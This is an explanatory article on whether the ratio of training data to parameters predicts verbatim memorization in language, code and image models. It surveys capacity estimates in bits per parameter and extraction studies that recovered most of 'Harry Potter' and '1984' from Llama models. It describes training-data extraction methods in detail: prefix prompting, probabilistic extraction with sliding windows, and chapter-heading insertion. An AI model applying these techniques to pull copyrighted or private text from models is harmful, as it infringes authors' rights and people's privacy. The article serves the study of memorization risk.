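# Does the ratio of training data to parameters predict verbatim memorization in language, code and image models?

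## The ratio, memorization and how extraction is tested

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and the training text is usually far larger than the set of parameters. Verbatim memorization occurs when the parameters store a training passage precisely enough for the model to reproduce it word for word. Researchers have found it in language, code and image models. It matters in disputes over privacy and copyright, and in interpreting test scores, since a model may have memorized the answers.

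Memorization looks unlikely because models have so much more training data than parameters. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released for download in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is roughly 1,900 tokens, or a few pages of prose, per parameter. No model of that size can hold all of its training text, and many people conclude that it holds only general patterns and no copies.

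Yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, recovered portions of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size and family. From the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program inserted chapter headings where the output would otherwise have ended, and the model produced the rest. The result scored 0.992 on a word-level similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. A model too small to store all its training data can therefore still store copies of parts of it.

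### How a language model produces text

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a model as a network of connected nodes in layers, with parameters that set the strengths of the connections. A program splits the input into tokens and passes them through the layers. The model then outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, an estimated probability that it comes next. After "once upon a", a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability.

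Training uses the same guessing. The training program runs a passage through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. No step saves the text for later use, but nothing prevents the model from memorizing a passage, and doing so would give the best possible predictions of it.

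The network outputs only probabilities, so a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes two common adjustments to sampling. The first, temperature, divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The second, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Studies of memorization often set k to 40.

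### The data-to-parameter ratio

The data-to-parameter ratio is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters, or, for image generators, the number of training images divided by parameters. The familiar reference point of 20 comes from the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated which mix of model size and training text gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of computation. One of its methods paired 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, and 67 billion parameters with 1.7 trillion. Another method gave 27 billion and 4.1 trillion tokens for the same model sizes, so 20 is a rough figure. It does not indicate how much a model can store.

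Developers now deliberately train far past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model costs less to run, so when many people will use it, the savings cover the cost of extra training. The paper gives ratios of about 143, 286 and 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smallest models of three Llama generations. The open model OLMo 3 7B was trained on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). SmolLM2-135M is an extreme case, with 2 trillion training tokens for 135 million parameters (*L20-Edu-135M*, 2026).

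| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal rule of 2022 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 1 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
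| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | 2 trillion | 14,800 |

These cases are fairly typical. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) checked 257 base models, meaning models before any training as a chatbot. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the ratio falls as models grow because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text. This pattern makes it hard to isolate the effect of the ratio by comparing released models, because a model with a low ratio is usually also a big model, and size may itself affect memorization.

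The ratio also depends on how tokens and parameters are counted. Developers often train on the same text more than once, and the usual figure includes the repeats, so 1,000 tokens per parameter may mean 1,000 different tokens or 250 tokens repeated four times. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and *Latent Feedback* gives a median of 1,640 tokens per *active* parameter for these models. But all the parameters can store information, so the total is probably the better divisor for studying memorization, and it gives a lower ratio.

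### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation, overfitting

A model has memorized a training item when its parameters store information specific to that item, beyond what general knowledge of such data would give. Completing a stranger's phone number requires such information, whereas completing "once upon a" with "time" requires only general knowledge of fairy tales. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, use a narrower definition, under which a model has memorized an item only if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it.

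Extraction is getting a model to reproduce a memorized item in its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve the word for deliberate attempts and call any such output regurgitation, whatever the user intended. If a person asks for an essay on taxi licences and receives three paragraphs of a newspaper article they didn't ask for, the model has regurgitated the article without anyone trying to extract it. Extraction and regurgitation happen when the model runs, after memorization has taken place during training. The memorized copy is in the parameters even if no prompt ever leads the model to output it.

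How much memorized data can be extracted from a model depends heavily on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2020 study, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159" and got the first 25 digits of pi under greedy decoding. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", the same model produced the first 799 digits.

A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text, because some memorized text may never come out in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) judged that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages higher probabilities than it gave any original passage in a later book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 attempts per passage.

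A model can memorize individual items without overfitting. It overfits when its predictions keep improving on the training data but get worse on new data. Developers check for this by measuring average error on held-out data, and that average can look healthy even when the parameters store some training items almost intact. The developers of Google's image generator Imagen reported no trouble with overfitting, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that it had memorized individual training images. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys similar evidence that larger language models memorize more and do so earlier in training, a pattern that overfitting does not fully explain.

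### The standard test

Discoverable extraction is the most common measurement. It goes back to work such as Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, and in its usual form it has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data and cut it in the middle.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as its prompt.
3. Generate 50 more tokens by greedy decoding.
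4. Count the passage as extracted only if all 50 match the original.

Researchers repeat this over a large sample and report the share of successes as the extraction rate. Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing the whole 800-gigabyte training set of one 6-billion-parameter model would take more than 30 years on a GPU, so they tested about 50,000 sequences at a time. The method works better on base models, which continue a text, than on chatbots, which reply to it.

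Tests use 50 tokens because an exact match that long is hard to produce through fluency alone. In the data of Carlini and colleagues, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, well beyond the length of a typical English sentence. Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested one large model on ten-token continuations of Wikipedia text and found that it matched comparable passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often as passages from inside it.

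Researchers have more freedom in choosing the prefix length, and their choice changes the measured extraction rate. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately weighted towards repeated text, 33% of sequences were extractable from a 6-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prefix, and 65% with a 450-token prefix. Access to the training data also makes a large difference. Earlier work that let GPT-2 generate text without training prefixes had identified only about 600 memorized examples in 40 gigabytes of data. Using prefixes, Carlini and colleagues showed that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training set. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and data differ, but a search without prefixes clearly misses a great deal of memorized text.

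### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding can miss a passage because of a single token. Hayes and colleagues show this with Pythia 12B, an open research model. For one training passage, the correct token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions of the continuation but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and diverged from the passage, so the passage failed the standard test. If it had chosen the second-ranked token, every later token would have been correct. Under top-k sampling, the model produces the full 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

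So Hayes and colleagues measure the extraction probability instead, the chance that a model, given the prefix, produces the exact continuation when it samples. It is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each taken with all the correct earlier tokens in place:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

The product of many probabilities shrinks quickly. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token p is about 60%, and at 50% it is less than one in a thousand trillion. To reach an extraction probability of even half a percent, a model must therefore be nearly certain of almost every token, and someone with only a general grasp of English and the subject could not predict ordinary prose that well.

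Running the model once over the prefix and the true continuation gives the probability of each correct token, and multiplying these gives p without drawing thousands of samples. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of extracting the continuation therefore takes 17 tries when p is 16.2% and about 600 when p is 0.5%.

Counting passages still requires a threshold. In their study of books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues set it at 0.1%, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. They chose this threshold to be cautious, and their figures are best read as lower bounds.

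Requiring an exact match also makes the standard test conservative. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B differs from the book only in having an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The standard test counts this as a failure, but a near-verbatim test, which allows a small number of edits, counts it as a success.

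### Recognizing a copied image

Image generators rarely reproduce a picture pixel for pixel, so researchers measure the distance between generated and training images. Nasr and colleagues square the difference between two images at every pixel value, average the squares and take the square root. The result ranges from 0, for identical images, to 1. When they prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a slightly grainy version of a training photograph of her, at a distance of 0.031. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognizable image of him, but it does not count as memorized because even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away.

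A fixed cut-off works less well where many images resemble each other. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the researchers used a relative test, described in *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025). It divides the distance to the closest training image by the average distance to a group of near neighbours, so a copy must be much closer to one training image than to the group as a whole. Among about a million generated images, the researchers found copies of 1,280 different training images.

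### What the ratio could settle

The argument from the ratio conflates three questions: how much a model can store in total, how much of the average training item it retains, and whether anyone can recover one particular item.

The total a model can memorize depends on its number of parameters and on how many bits each can hold, which researchers have measured. More training text does not raise that capacity. The ratio is useful here only for judging whether the data exceed the capacity, as they plainly do for Llama 3 8B.

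The ratio of training data to parameters is the right measure of how much a model can retain of the average item. If a model of the same size is trained on ten times as much text, the total it can retain stays the same, so the most it can retain per token, on average, falls to a tenth. At 1,900 tokens per parameter, that average must be very small.

A low average does not predict how much of a particular item a model has memorized, because memorization can be very uneven. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues drew random 100-token sequences from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in the training data of the Llama models, and could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. They compare single works by extraction coverage, the share of a work's characters that lie in passages whose extraction probability exceeds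 a stated threshold. With the threshold at 1%, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, was 91% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.4% for Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although both books were in its training data.

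## How many bits a parameter can hold

A model's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can store about its training data. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options. Specifying one token out of 2,048 equally likely ones takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

The storage a model's parameters take up sets a hard ceiling on its capacity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) estimates a model's size as the number of parameters times the bits needed to store each one. A model with a million 16-bit parameters therefore takes up 16 million bits. If two training sets produce exactly the same file, nobody can tell from the file which one the developers used, so no training method can store more than 16 million bits about the data in that model. Experiments show that training stays far below this ceiling.

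### Measuring with random strings

Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring capacity because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge. Random strings avoid this problem because one string doesn't help predict another. If a model predicts a random training string better than chance, its parameters must contain information about that string.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Transformers are the network design behind most current language models.

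To turn predictions into bits, they used a standard link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a good code can record that token in −log₂ p bits for anyone who also has the model. Without the model, recording a random token takes 11 bits. With a model that gives the correct token a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit, and the other 10 must come from the parameters. Over a whole dataset, with a vocabulary of V tokens, this gives:

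stored bits = (number of tokens × log₂ V) − (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens)

The first term is the entropy of the dataset, meaning the number of bits needed to record the data without a model. The second is the code length of the dataset under the trained model. The amount the model has stored ranges from nothing, when it predicts no better than chance and the two terms are equal, to the whole dataset, when it gives every correct token a probability of 1 and the second term is zero.

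One dataset in the study had 4,096 sequences, or 262,144 tokens. At 11 bits per token, its entropy was 2.88 million bits. A model with 667,000 parameters stored 2.29 million of these bits, or 3.4 per parameter. The 0.59 million bits it did not store come to about 2.3 per token. This is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 21%, compared with 0.05% for guessing. Storing this much information does not necessarily make the text extractable. If every correct token had a probability of 21%, the chance of sampling 50 in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁴.

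The models stored nearly all of the data in small datasets. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is their estimate of capacity. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *How much can language models memorize?*, reports the same figure.

### Synthetic facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. Picking one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits, and picking one of 263 employers takes 8. All six choices take 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name, so the facts about a million people contain about 55 million bits.

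A program turned the facts into short English biographies, and the researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. They counted only the bits in the names and facts, since the stock phrases are the same for everyone. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned almost all of it. The exact design of the network made little difference.

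The biographies' wording and sentence order changed almost every time, so the figure of 2 bits measures stored facts and is weak evidence about exact text. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried giving each person a single fixed biography and repeating it 1,000 times. Capacity was slightly lower, which they attributed to the model using some of it for sentence structure. They had earlier found that models trained this way can recite a biography but can hardly answer questions about the person.

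Repetition mattered much more. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then kept the 100 appearances but added biographies of 100 million other invented people, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The amount stored about the original people fell by a factor of about 20. The added text seems to have interfered with learning rather than filled up the model, which learned almost nothing about the extra people because each one appeared so rarely. When the added text repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. So the other text in the training data can keep a model far below its capacity for a given set of facts.

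### Numerical precision

When Morris and colleagues doubled the storage per parameter from 16 to 32 bits, mean capacity rose by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters after training. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on capacity, even for models storing 2 bits per parameter, which is about a quarter of the absolute limit for 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Some of that loss may be due to the rounding method, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training as well.

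### Other estimates

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, suspected that earlier studies had trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They used random three-part facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest model that could recall every one. Each fact could appear up to 40,000 times during training. They found a capacity of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite the much longer training.

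Two other studies found fewer bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. The strings' frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies in a language roughly do: the second most common string appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. They estimated about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer models.

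Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying when small models move from memorizing arithmetic answers to working them out, and needed a capacity figure for comparison. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label containing 6.8 bits of information. They used the same formula as Morris and colleagues, but applied it only to the labels.

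| Study | Material | Times a model saw each item | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token sequences | Fewer as the dataset grew | Any gain over chance | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | Gain over chance on names and facts | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | Gain over chance on names and facts | About 1 |
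| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | Up to 40,000 | Facts, if the model recalls all of them | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | About 40 to 4 million | Strings with 90% of digits correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | Gain over chance on labels | About 0.8 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread comes from uneven repetition. With the training settings Nguyen and colleagues used for their twelve-layer models, the most common string would appear about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. Most of the training repeated strings that the models had already memorized.

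Nguyen and colleagues' estimate also depends on how they score each string. They credit a string with its full 100 bits once the model predicts 90% of the digits correctly, and with nothing before that, even if the model has partly learned it. The rule also gives too much credit for some strings, because 53 bits are in principle enough to reproduce a random 100-digit string with 90% accuracy. They say that their estimate may depend on the threshold, the optimizer and the way they sampled the strings.

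Song and Ye trained their models in a way that discourages memorization. They used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. They also stopped a run after 100 passes without enough improvement. Their models were tiny, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. They describe their maxima as the most storage they achieved on the datasets they tried, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

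The figures in the other studies also show how much a model stored under one training procedure, so a low estimate doesn't refute a higher one. Even the experiment with the highest figure may not have reached the limit. Basareh and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so the models saw each sequence less often as the dataset grew.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits is harder to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count what the model stores about phrasing, and Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, whereas Morris and colleagues count every fraction of a bit. The studies also differ in how they count parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li exclude parameters for vocabulary that never occurs in the biographies, which reduces one standard model from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Dividing by the full 124 million would lower their estimate from 2 bits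 to 1.4, widening the gap. A cautious reading is that a well-trained transformer can store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

### Growth with model size

The studies agree much better on how capacity grows. Doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the number of bits. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1, which means proportional growth. Song and Ye's measurements lie almost exactly on a straight line, and Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter across a 500-fold range of model sizes.

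Basareh and colleagues find that capacity settles at about 2 bits per parameter when they count all the parameters. Their headline result, that capacity grows exponentially with the model's width, appears to contradict the findings above, but it leaves out the embedding table. This table holds the list of numbers that represents each token, and the width is the length of that list. In their largest experiment, the table made up 99% of the model. The other 4,617 parameters would have had to hold about 150 bits each to store the facts, which contained about 700,000 bits. A 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be in the table.

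Basareh and colleagues summarize *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* as showing that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. About a thousand parameters could then hold a million facts. But a million random yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about a thousand bits of precision. The theorem reduces the number of parameters by giving each one far more bits than real models can.

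Allen-Zhu and Li tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. An ordinary model could store only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter, counting all parameters in both. This supports using total rather than active parameters in the data-to-parameter ratio.

### From small experiments to large language models

If these rates hold for Llama 3 8B, it can store 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6. But Llama 3 8B is 400 times the size of the largest model in the random-token experiment and 16 times the size of the largest in the biography experiments. Capacity may well keep growing linearly with parameter count up to that size, but none of these experiments tested it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the undisclosed sizes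 of commercial models from the facts they store, but it doesn't measure that range independently.

Predictions of how large a model must be to store real knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarizes an earlier study in which Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes. The two collections differ, but the amount of training probably explains much of the gap. Basareh and colleagues note that recall in that earlier study kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

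Real text also differs from random data in ways that have opposite effects on how much a model can memorize. A language model has to use some of its capacity for grammar and general knowledge, which leaves less for particular passages. Morris and colleagues also trained on real text, and memorization of individual items declined once the data exceeded capacity. But general knowledge also means that each passage takes less capacity to store, because the model needs only the bits it could not have predicted.

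Basareh and colleagues saw a simple version of this saving in one of their datasets, where every fact implied its reverse, as when two people are siblings. After thorough tuning, smaller models could memorize as many of these facts as larger models could memorize random ones. With lighter tuning, the models needed as much width for the structured facts as for the random ones.

### Image generators

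No one seems to have published a measurement of bits per parameter for an image generator. Studies of diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps, count training images instead. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) finds that larger diffusion models can memorize larger training sets, and *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) defines a model's effective memorization by the size of the largest training set it can mostly reproduce.

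The closest work that measures information in bits is on image classifiers. *Déjà Vu* (2018) trained networks to recognize which images belonged to a chosen set and calculated how much information that takes. By its formula, picking out 1,000 images from a million requires about 11 bits per image. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square, takes up about 24,600 bits, so recognizing an image requires far less information than reproducing it. The paper assumed, rather than measured, a capacity of about one bit per parameter.

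The language-model constants can't simply be applied to image generators. Converting a count of memorized images into bits would require knowing how much of each image the model had stored, and a generated copy can differ slightly from the original at every pixel.

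## What limited capacity implies for any one book or passage

The argument that a model with far more training data than capacity holds no copies has four steps:

1. A model can store only a limited amount of information about its training data.
2. The training data contain far more information than that.
3. Therefore the model does not store most of its training data.
4. Therefore the model does not store any work word for word.

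The first three statements hold for current large language models. The last one doesn't follow from them, because a limit on total capacity doesn't determine how the model divides that capacity among its training items. A model with room for only a small fraction of its training data could still store some books or passages in full.

Morris and colleagues prove a formal version of the limit. It applies to a dataset whose items come independently from the same source:

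sum of the bits stored about each item ≤ bits stored about the whole dataset ≤ bits of information in the model

The inequality limits the total information a model can store across all items. The model can store none of a particular item, all of it, or any amount in between, as long as the total stays within capacity. If the capacity is C bits and each item takes b bits, the model can store at most C ÷ b items in full.

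Limited capacity implies that a model holds no copies only if the model spreads its capacity roughly evenly over its training data. In some experiments this is close to true. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text after removing every duplicate, so no 64-token passage occurred more often than another. With the smallest datasets, they could extract every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the extraction rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for text the models had never seen, and they attribute the remaining successful extractions to generalization. For training data like this, it is reasonable to infer from "most of it is not stored" that none of it is.

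The training data of commercial models are less even, because developers remove duplicates imperfectly and a famous text may occur many times. If a model predicts that text badly, every copy adds to its total error, so storing the text reduces the error much more than storing a page that occurs once.

### The arithmetic for Llama 3.1 70B

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 252 billion bits. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so an even division would give each token 0.017 bits. If English prose contains about 1 bit of information per character and a token averages four characters, the training text contains about 60 trillion bits, and the model could store at most 0.4% of it in full.

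The first *Harry Potter* novel is about 106,000 tokens long, according to Cooper and colleagues, or about 440,000 characters at a little over four characters per token. Storing it at 1 bit per character would take 440,000 bits, or 55 kilobytes, which is under two millionths of the model's capacity.

An even share of the capacity for a book of that length would be about 1,800 bits, enough for roughly a page. Storing the whole novel would take about 250 times that share, but still only a tiny fraction of the model's total capacity. That total could hold about 570,000 novels of this length, nearly three times the number of books in Books3.

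These figures assume that 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model 3,500 times larger than any in that experiment, count repeated training text as new, and reserve no capacity for grammar and general knowledge. One bit per character is a rough guess at how much of a novel a good language model can't predict, and the true figure varies with the book and the model.

The conclusion about a single book holds even if all these assumptions are far off. If the model holds only 2 bits per parameter and stores the novel as uncompressed text, at 8 bits per character, the novel takes up 0.0025% of the capacity. If 99.9% of the original 252 billion bits go to other things, the remainder can still hold about 570 compressed novels.

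A model with limited capacity therefore cannot have memorized everything in its training data, but it could have memorized many complete books. Only measurements of particular works can show which ones it has stored.

### Searching a whole book

Cooper and colleagues made such measurements on 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3. They drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta.

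Random samples from a whole training set reveal little about any one work, so Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time. At each position, they calculated the extraction probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows.

The windows overlap heavily because outsiders don't know how a developer's training program cut up the text, and a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard from another. Fifty tokens are about 200 characters, so each character is in the target text of about 20 windows. Extraction coverage counts a character if any of those windows passes the threshold.

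The method also shows roughly how much information a model has stored about a passage. Because a model's predictions can be used to compress text, a 50-token continuation that the model gives a probability of 0.1% can be recorded in about 10 bits. With a model that had only general knowledge, the same continuation would take about 200 bits, at 1 bit per character. If both figures are right, the parameters must contain about 190 bits specific to that passage.

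### Could the model have guessed?

Morris and colleagues object that a model's output does not by itself prove memorization, since a model that can add may correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The objection is fair, although a page of a novel is much harder to guess than a sum. A matched comparison can test it by running the same extraction test on similar material that the model never saw.

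In one kind of comparison, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Given prefixes of up to 800 tokens from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the model reproduced text in only four small areas of the book, all of them famous quotations that also appear widely online. One was from the King James Bible and another from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

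For the other comparison, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. One was Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable passage among about 62,000 windows had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, even with a long prefix. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues require.

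So fluency and a good prefix do not produce these results. The threshold is far stricter than it needs to be. In a calibrated follow-up, Cooper and colleagues found that probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, were enough to support a claim of memorization.

The coverage figures are also low because they rely on short prefixes. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. But long stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the extraction threshold at every prefix length.

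### Most books barely, a few almost whole

The average rate of about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B comes from a separate test. Cooper and colleagues took ten random passages from each of 4,000 books in Books3, then repeated this twice with new samples. The 0.6% rate was the highest among the 13 models they tested this way. Defendants in copyright cases have cited low averages like this one to support their claim that memorization is a rare bug.

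Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than half of at least 15 of them. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage was 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 91% for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and 89% for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage was 81% for *1984* because the Books3 file includes an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized. Passages covering 54% of the file had an extraction probability of at least 25%, so someone with the right prefix would need about four tries to extract each one.

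Even if those 15 books averaged a million characters each, storing all of them would take about 15 million bits, or 0.006% of the model's estimated capacity, so they would barely affect a corpus-wide average.

The 0.6% average and the coverage figures measure slightly different things. The average tests each random passage against the threshold once, while a character counts as covered if any of about 20 passages that include it passes. This raises coverage somewhat, but it applies equally to every book, so it can't explain why one book scores 96% and another 0.4%. The 200 books also don't indicate how common heavy memorization is in Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included popular titles.

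Memorization can be just as uneven within a book. Coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power* was 14% for Llama 3.1 70B. The book is a collection of essays, and much of the memorized text is in one, "The Case for Reparations", which first appeared in *The Atlantic*. When Cooper and colleagues gave the model only the essay's opening sentence, it produced about the first 68% of the essay, some 10,000 words, nearly word for word. The main differences were punctuation, missing section headings, and numerals where the book spells numbers out.

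All these experiments used open-weight models, but researchers have also recovered long book passages from some deployed chat systems.

### One book, three ratios

If the data-to-parameter ratio predicted whether a model memorizes a particular work, models with similar ratios would memorize similar amounts of the same book, and models with higher ratios would memorize less. Three models trained on Books3 allow a rough test. Llama 3.1 70B has a ratio of 214 training tokens per parameter. Llama 1 65B has about 22, based on the 1.4 trillion training tokens reported in Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*. Pythia 12B has about 25, based on the usual figure of about 300 billion tokens.

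At a 1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 0.40% for Pythia 12B and more than 60 times as high, 25.48%, for Llama 1 65B, although the two models have almost the same ratio of training data to parameters. Coverage was 90.89% for Llama 3.1 70B, which has a ratio about ten times as high.

Average capacity per training token did not predict the models' coverage of this book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, divided evenly across training tokens, Llama 1 65B could store 0.17 bits per token and Llama 3.1 70B could store 0.017. The newer model covered more than three times as much of the book despite having a tenth of the average capacity per token.

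Adding more models and books shows the same thing. These coverage figures from Cooper and colleagues use the 0.1% threshold:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *1984* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 2.2% | 13.3% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 25 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 22 | 34.8% | 67.3% | 0.3% |
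| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 36.4% | 71.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 93.7% | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 214 | 96.3% | 81.2% | 0.4% |

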